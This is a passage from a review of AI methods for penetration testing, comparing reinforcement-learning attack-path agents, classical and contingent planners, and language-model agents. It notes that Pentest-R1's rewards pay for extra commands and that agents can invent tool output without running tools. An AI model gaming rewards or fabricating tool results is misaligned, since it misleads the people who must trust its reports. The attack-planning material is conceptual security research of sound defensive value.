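The result with 25 blocks was certain in advance because the researchers chose those blocks to leave no route. With fewer than 25, some route always remains, and the experiment shows that a learner can find it. So defenders who test their blocks only against past attack patterns will overestimate how well the blocks work. The honeyfiles in the ransomware study looked more effective than they were for the same reason.

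It is harder to say how much they will overestimate, because the conditions favour the attacker. The defence never changes in 1,000 attempts. The attacker knows the map well enough to ignore moves that can't lead to the target, and a failed move never gets it thrown out. It loses 50 points each time it runs into a block and gains 1,000 for success, so it could hit 19 blocks in one attempt and still gain points overall. Most security teams would presumably have responded by then. The graph also combines the habits of many attackers and doesn't represent any one company's machines, so its routes are sequences of techniques, not paths that an administrator could close.

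The usual remedy is to train against a variety of opponents, but this has a drawback. McFadden and colleagues trained some defending agents against both of their simulated attackers, the one that heads straight for the critical server and the one that wanders.

| Attackers in training | Score against direct attacker | Score against wandering attacker | Score against a mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct only | −19.0 | −104.1 | −61.4 |
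| Wandering only | −79.0 | −61.0 | −70.2 |
| Both | −40.2 | −79.2 | −60.2 |

Agents trained against both attackers avoided the worst failures, but they did worse against each attacker than specialists trained only against that one. Against the mixture, they were hardly better than agents trained only against the direct attacker. A specialist may serve defenders better if they have reason to expect one kind of attacker. Otherwise, the generalist is the safer choice.

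### Choosing what to fix

Finding a path leaves the defender with the question of what to spend money on. Huff, Dale and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Cybersecurity Governance for Mitigation Planning with Attack-Path Modeling and Reinforcement Learning*, start from that question and train the defender instead of the attacker. Their method works as follows:

1. An organisation rates its own security practices using a framework from the standards agency NIST. A language model has scored how strongly each practice supports each possible defensive measure.
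2. A DQN agent chooses a set of measures within a budget. Measures cost more for organisations with less mature practices.
3. Ten simulated attackers try sequences of techniques modelled on documented attacks. The defender wins only if all ten run out of resources before any of them causes serious harm.
4. After training, a search reconstructs the likeliest attack paths, so that staff can see which step each measure would interrupt.
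5. A standard optimisation method picks the measures with the highest total value for the money available.

The reconstruction in step 4 is an advantage over a bare recommendation because a security team that disagrees with a measure can look at the attack path behind it and argue about whether that path is plausible.

The measured gain from learning is small. In 1,000 simulated episodes, the agent won 37.5% of the time, while a comparison method with the same knowledge of attackers and measures but no learning won 33.9%. If the two sets of results were independent, the difference would be about 1.7 standard errors. In a second evaluation, with 7,000 episodes per method, the agent won 2.6% and the comparison method 1.8%. That gap is too large to be chance, but both defenders lost nearly every time.

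Defenders win an episode only if they stop all ten attackers, so the win rates understate how often they stop each one. If the attackers were equally capable and independent, winning 37.5% of episodes would mean stopping each attacker about 91% of the time. The drop from 37.5% to 2.6% is more troubling. Huff and colleagues attribute it to evaluation conditions in which attackers persisted for longer. Those conditions made far more difference than the choice between the two methods, and a real organisation cannot know which conditions it faces.

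Huff and colleagues also produced plans for two real school districts in the United States that were similar in size and faced similar threats. Both plans included dividing up the network, monitoring the behaviour of individual machines, training users and restricting changes to system settings. The second district's plan added policies on how people use their accounts, because its practices for detecting and responding to attacks were less mature. The advice is sensible, but most security consultants would give it to most school districts, so two similar plans can't show whether the method adapts to its client.

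### Has anyone measured the benefit?

None of the Deloitte and Virginia Tech group's studies measured a real organisation's security before and after defenders acted on a learned path. Their evidence that the paths are useful comes from results inside models, an expert's opinion of one set of paths, and the planted-misconfiguration test, which also used a modelled network. The school-district work is closer to practice because it starts from real assessments, but it compares two plans, not the districts' security before and after carrying them out.

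Confirming that a path exists would not show that the method helps defenders, because a security team without an agent would also have fixed something. A fair test would give comparable organisations the same repair budget, with some choosing repairs from learned paths and others from their usual list of severe vulnerabilities. Independent testers would then attack all of them without knowing which list each had used. Retraining the agent and measuring the fall in its reward would take much less work, but this would evaluate the repairs with the same model used to recommend them, so any connection missing from the model would be missed both times.

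## Is reinforcement learning needed, given planners and language-model agents?

Reinforcement learning finds attack paths by trial and error. A planner instead calculates them from a written description of the network. A language-model agent looks for them on running machines, using a language model to read the output of security tools and choose the next command. Reinforcement learning was unnecessary for the attack graphs in the group's two 2021 papers, because a textbook calculation could have solved them.

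### Solving a known graph

Those graphs had 955 and 1,617 vertices, and Gangupantulu and colleagues had fixed every state, transition probability and reward before training began. An MDP that small suits dynamic programming, which works out the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it. One version, value iteration, starts with a guess for every state and repeats the update

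Vₖ₊₁(s) = maxₐ Σ P(s, a, s′) × (R + γVₖ(s′))

where Vₖ(s) is the value of state s after k rounds, R is the reward for the move, and the sum covers every possible next state s′.

Take three hosts from the invented firm: the web server, the print server and the payroll database. Suppose that an attack on the print server works six times in ten, an attack from there on the database works nine times in ten, reaching the database earns 100 points, and γ is 0.9. All values start at 0. In the first round, the print server's value becomes

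0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 0.9 × 0 = 90

The web server stays at 0, because taking the print server earns nothing by itself. In the second round, the web server's value becomes

0.6 × 0.9 × 90 + 0.4 × 0.9 × 0 = 48.6

Value spreads backwards from the goal, one host per round. After more rounds, it settles at about 98.9 for the print server and 83.4 for the web server.

On the larger 2021 graph, each round would go through 4,331 edges. With γ = 0.99, about 920 rounds would reduce an error of 100 points to 0.01. That is roughly four million small calculations, which a laptop can finish in seconds. The DQN agent in the firewall study needed 850,000 training steps on a smaller graph. Each step involved a neural network, and the agent had no guarantee of finding the best path.

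A single run of value iteration also finds the best action from every vertex, so ten runs, one for each vertex near a crown jewel, could replace the 200 agents in the earlier CJA-RL example. These runs would not need the depth-first rewards that helped the agents learn.

In *Automated Generation and Analysis of Attack Graphs*, Sheyner, Haines and colleagues (2002) automated the construction of attack graphs. Red teams had built them by hand, which was impractical beyond about a hundred nodes. In the same year, Jha, Sheyner and Wing treated attack graphs as MDPs and used value iteration to calculate an intruder's chance of success. Cody suggests that this may be the earliest reinforcement learning on attack graphs. Most people would call it planning, since value iteration needs the whole model in advance and doesn't learn from experience.

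### When a shortest-path search is enough

Some problems don't even need value iteration. *Simulated Penetration Testing* (Hoffmann, 2015) describes a model with a known network and a single target, in which each attack leads from one controlled host to one new host and the attacker never loses a host. Finding the attack with the lowest total cost is then a shortest-path problem, with the cost of each exploit as the length of its edge, and Dijkstra's algorithm solves it.

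Steps that can fail don't necessarily make the problem harder. If an attacker has one try at each step, the chance of completing a path is the product of the steps' success probabilities. The path with the largest product is also the one with the smallest sum of −log p, so the same algorithm finds it. The two-step path above would succeed 54% of the time, while a three-step path with a 0.9 chance at each step would succeed 73% of the time, so the search would choose the longer path.

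Shortest-path search is not enough when the best next step depends on earlier results. An intruder whose attack fails can switch to another route, so the best plan has branches. Rewards along the way also complicate the search, because they can make a detour worthwhile.

Six years before the group's first papers, Hoffmann also identified the problem of endless retries in MDPs and proposed allowing each exploit only one attempt per target. The state must then record what the attacker has already tried, so the number of states grows quickly.

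### Planners on larger networks

Core Security, which sells penetration-testing software, has used a classical planner commercially since 2010. According to Hoffmann, its product first scans the network, then plans attacks on the most plausible configuration and offers several plans for a person to consider. It also keeps statistics on how often each exploit works on hosts with a given observed configuration. Those statistics are a better source of success probabilities than the 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 in the group's MDPs, although Core Security used them only to adjust the cost of each action.

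The initial scans take time and create traffic, and they leave some uncertainty. In *POMDPs Make Better Hackers*, Sarraute, Buffet and Hoffmann (2012) therefore planned scans and attacks together. In their example, an attacker has two exploits that both fail if a certain protection is active. Success is worth 100 points and each attempt costs 10. At first the second exploit has about a 20% chance of working, so it is worth trying:

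100 × 0.20 − 10 = 10

If the first exploit fails, the protection is probably active, and the second exploit's chance of success drops to about 5%. Its expected value is then −5, so the attacker should try something else. The group's 2021 MDPs can't represent this, because a failed attack in those models reveals nothing.

The full calculation was too slow for whole networks, so Sarraute and colleagues solved it for single machines and combined the results. On networks of up to six machines, this shortcut lost 1.96% of the attack's value on average and 14.1% at most. With about 100 machines and 100 exploits, it took under 37 seconds on a computer with 3 GB of memory.

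In *Partially Observable Contingent Planning for Penetration Testing*, Shmaryahu, Shani and colleagues (2017) replaced probabilities with lists of possibilities. Their planner produces a branching plan that specifies what to do after each success or failure. They scanned a large organisation's network and kept the roughly 35 hosts with serious vulnerabilities. The planner took 116 seconds to produce a plan with 1,453 nodes. An equivalent POMDP would have had about 2⁸⁷⁵⁰ states.

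On much smaller samples from that network, Shmaryahu and colleagues compared the planner with a POMDP solver, which takes account of probabilities and costs:

| Machines | States | POMDP solver, seconds | Contingent planner, seconds | Reward given up by the planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 125 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 20% |
| 2 | 203 | 0.75 | 0.009 | 12% |
| 2 | 493 | 5.1 | 0.009 | 7% |
| 3 | 4,913 | 587 | 0.18 | 9% |
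| 3 | 8,323 | 3,349 | 0.19 | 18% |
| 3 | 20,213 | No result | 0.3 | Unknown |

The planner is much faster, at some loss of quality. The test on the large network shows that the planner scales, but the researchers never carried out its attacks, so the test doesn't show that they would work. They also gave it each host's true configuration along with a few false alternatives, so it had less to discover than an intruder would. Hoffmann also warns that even if a planner fails because its model contains no attack, this doesn't prove that the network is safe.

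### Where learning has a case

The Deloitte and Virginia Tech group's studies report no comparison between their agents and a planner on the same network. The closest is the 2020 experiment by Hu and colleagues, in which a simple table lookup would have been more reliable than the trained agent. Shmaryahu and colleagues compared two planning methods but did not include a learned agent. The case for reinforcement learning therefore rests mostly on the kinds of problems that planners handle badly.

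A very large number of states is a weaker argument for reinforcement learning than it seems. Host-by-host models have far too many states for value iteration. A neural network doesn't need a list of them, but neither do classical and contingent planners, as the 35-host plan shows.

A better argument for reinforcement learning is that people have to write down less about the environment. *Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning* (2025) points out that classical planning assumes a static target, a fully known starting state and actions with certain effects. A reinforcement-learning agent needs only a simulator that returns the result of each action. In the group's command-and-control study, old upload totals decayed over time and the firewall changed its settings in response to the agent. Describing these changes to a planner would be awkward, though perhaps not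 impossible.

The case for reinforcement learning is strongest when the defender reacts, especially if the defender is itself a trained program whose behaviour nobody can express as a short list of rules. Hoffmann left defenders out of the planning models, partly to tackle simpler problems first and partly because an intrusion is more or less over once someone notices it. In the group's ransomware study, by contrast, retraining the agent against new decoys changed how valuable the defence appeared.

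The answer is less certain for unknown networks. A planner needs a list of the configurations each host might have, while a trained policy could in principle respond to whatever it finds. But trained agents have so far generalised well only when researchers chose their training networks carefully.

### From trained policies to language models

*The Role of AI in Modern Penetration Testing* (2025) is a review of 58 peer-reviewed studies. Curtis and Eisty could classify 54 of them by the phase of a penetration test that they addressed. Of those, 42 used reinforcement learning and only four used language models. Most of the work focused on finding weaknesses and attack paths, while five papers dealt with reporting or repair.

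*A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) covers 81 papers, nearly all about language-model agents. Two date from 2023, 37 from 2025 and 29 from the first half of 2026. The survey isn't directly comparable with Curtis and Eisty's review because He and colleagues looked specifically for language models and included preprints, whereas Curtis and Eisty excluded work without peer review and one of their database searches stopped at 2024. Together, the reviews show rapid growth in language-model research, but they don't show a decline in the older kind.

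According to He and colleagues, language-model agents developed in four overlapping phases. In 2023, a language model suggested steps and a person typed the commands. Later agents ran the tools themselves, but long tests filled their working memory with old output. Researchers then divided the work among several agents. Since 2025, some researchers have trained the models by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether the agent succeeded. Many of these checks come from capture-the-flag exercises, security puzzles in which the player must find a hidden piece of text called the flag.

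Kong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Pentest-R1*, trained a model with 8 billion parameters in two stages. They first rewarded it for predicting the expert's next command in more than 500 expert walkthroughs. They then trained it on the results of its own attempts at capture-the-flag tasks in an isolated environment.

Both stages used an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation. The model makes several attempts at the same task, and training favours those that do better than average. If attempt i earns reward Rᵢ, the comparison is

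Aᵢ = Rᵢ − average reward of the group

If four attempts earn 1, 0.2, 0 and 0 points, their average is 0.3. Subtracting that average gives the first attempt a score of 0.7 and the others scores below zero. The method limits the size of each update, as PPO does, but needs no critic. The model learns nothing when all four attempts earn the same reward, so Kong and colleagues gave 0.1 points for each valid command that ran successfully, in addition to the 1 point for a flag.

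Those small rewards resemble the ones in the attack-path studies and have a similar flaw. An agent that finds the flag immediately earns 1 point, but one that runs seven other valid commands first earns 1.7. The flaw seems to have done little harm, since the trained model used 31% fewer tokens (the fragments of text that language models process) than the original on the benchmark Cybench.

The researchers tested versions of the model on two sets of tasks. The figures show the percentage that each version solved in at least one of three attempts:

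| Training | AutoPenBench, 33 tasks | Cybench, 40 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 7.5 |
| Imitation of the walkthroughs | 3.0 | 7.5 |
| Reinforcement learning on the walkthroughs | 9.1 | 12.5 |
| Reinforcement learning on live exercises | 9.1 | 10.0 |
| Both kinds of reinforcement learning | 24.2 | 15.0 |

The number of tasks solved on AutoPenBench rose from one to eight, which is a substantial gain. On Cybench it rose from three to six, which could easily be partly due to luck. The comparison with imitation is useful because both versions used the same walkthroughs, and only the one trained by reinforcement learning improved.

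Reinforcement learning serves a different purpose here than in the attack-path studies. The Deloitte and Virginia Tech group trained agents from scratch on one network, whereas Kong and colleagues trained a model that already had a good deal of knowledge about computers and tested it on tasks outside its training exercises. Neither benchmark mainly tests movement through a large network, so the results don't show that the training helps an agent find attack paths.

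### Results on networks of several hosts

*A Red Teaming Framework for Evaluating Robustness of AI-enabled Security Orchestration* (May 2026) compares language models, reinforcement learning and a combination of the two. Five coordinated agents defended the simulated company network and restored hosts when they found signs of an attack. In the combined agent, a language model proposed a goal and a target every 20 steps, or sooner after a failure, and a PPO agent chose each action. An episode counted as a success if the attacker took over at least one host beyond its starting point.

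| Attacker | Successful episodes out of 200 |
|---|---|
| PPO alone | 0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B alone | 2 |
| Foundation-Sec-8B alone | 13 |
| QwQ-32B alone, the best language model | 60 |
| Foundation-Sec-8B with PPO | 188 |
| Qwen3-1.7B with PPO | 200 |

PPO alone got stuck repeating one scanning action. The researchers acknowledge that PPO could do better than its result of 0, because they designed the rewards for the combined agent and did not adjust them for PPO. The group's command-and-control agent, which had rewards designed for it, completed 78% of its campaigns.

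The combined agent's success is also hard to attribute to the language model's reasoning, because Qwen3-1.7B is tiny by current standards and almost always failed alone. It may have helped mainly by steering PPO towards the right kind of action at the right time, which a few fixed rules might also do. Replacing the language model with such rules would have tested this.

Other comparisons have had mixed results. The same paper cites two of them. In one, by Rigaki and colleagues, untrained language models matched or beat reinforcement-learning attackers in most scenarios. In the other, by Castro and colleagues, teams of reinforcement-learning defenders did better, averaging −493 points against −2,547 for teams of language models. Which method performs better seems to depend heavily on the simulator and the choice of model.

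He and colleagues report that agents do poorly on benchmarks closer to real tests. Agents scored an average of 0.41 on the separate stages of a penetration test, but fully autonomous ones completed fewer than 6% of whole tests. In a benchmark with several hosts, every agent scored zero on tasks that required bypassing a web application firewall. Many of these figures come from older, weaker models, so they are poor evidence of what language models can do in late 2026. Anthropic's result with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the replica of the Equifax breach shows much greater ability on at least one network.

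Planners and language models can also work together. CHECKMATE, a 2025 system from *Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning*, uses a language model to work out what each action has revealed or changed, and a planner to track which actions are now possible. For example, once the system finds a web application, it can run tests on that application. The language model supplies information that classical planning would need in advance, and the planner keeps the plan coherent over a long test.

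### What each approach asks of a security team

| | Planner | Agent trained in simulation | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Description of hosts, connections and exploits | Simulator and rewards | Tools and access to machines |
| Cost | Seconds or minutes per plan in the studies above | Minutes to days of training | Computing costs for every attempt |
| Repeatability | Usually the same plan from the same input | Varies between training runs | Varies between attempts |
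| Checking a path | Each step has stated conditions | Path is visible, reasons are not | Logs show commands and results |
| Risk to live systems | None from planning itself | None while in simulation | Can disrupt machines |

A planner needs few resources to run, but someone must first describe the network to it. A simulator for reinforcement learning needs much the same information, and the agent must then be trained. Training with PPO took under ten minutes in the surveillance study, while the 2026 red-teaming experiments allowed each run up to 48 hours on powerful processors. A language-model agent can begin with far less preparation, which helps a company that lacks an accurate inventory of its machines.

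Published scores can mislead when agents don't succeed consistently. He and colleagues describe an experiment that repeated one attack scenario 100 times per agent, with success rates from 25% to 85%. A single attempt would be weak evidence of how reliable any of these agents is. Counting only the best of several attempts can make an agent look much more dependable than it is. An agent that succeeds a quarter of the time has a 58% chance of at least one success in three independent attempts.

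A planner's path is the easiest to check because an analyst can compare each condition with the firewall rules and scan results. A simulated agent's path allows similar checks, but the analyst can't easily learn why the agent preferred it to another. A language-model agent can offer stronger evidence, since a successful command on a real machine confirms that the step works. The analyst still needs independent logs, because agents can invent tool output without running the tool, as He and colleagues describe.

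Obtaining that evidence creates the main risk. Sarraute and colleagues' model allows for exploits that crash the target when they fail, and a language-model agent that tries one on a live payroll server could do real damage. Running the agent on an isolated copy avoids this, but the team must build a copy that matches the original. A planner could reduce that work by identifying the few machines and connections a proposed path depends on, so the team needs to copy and test only those.
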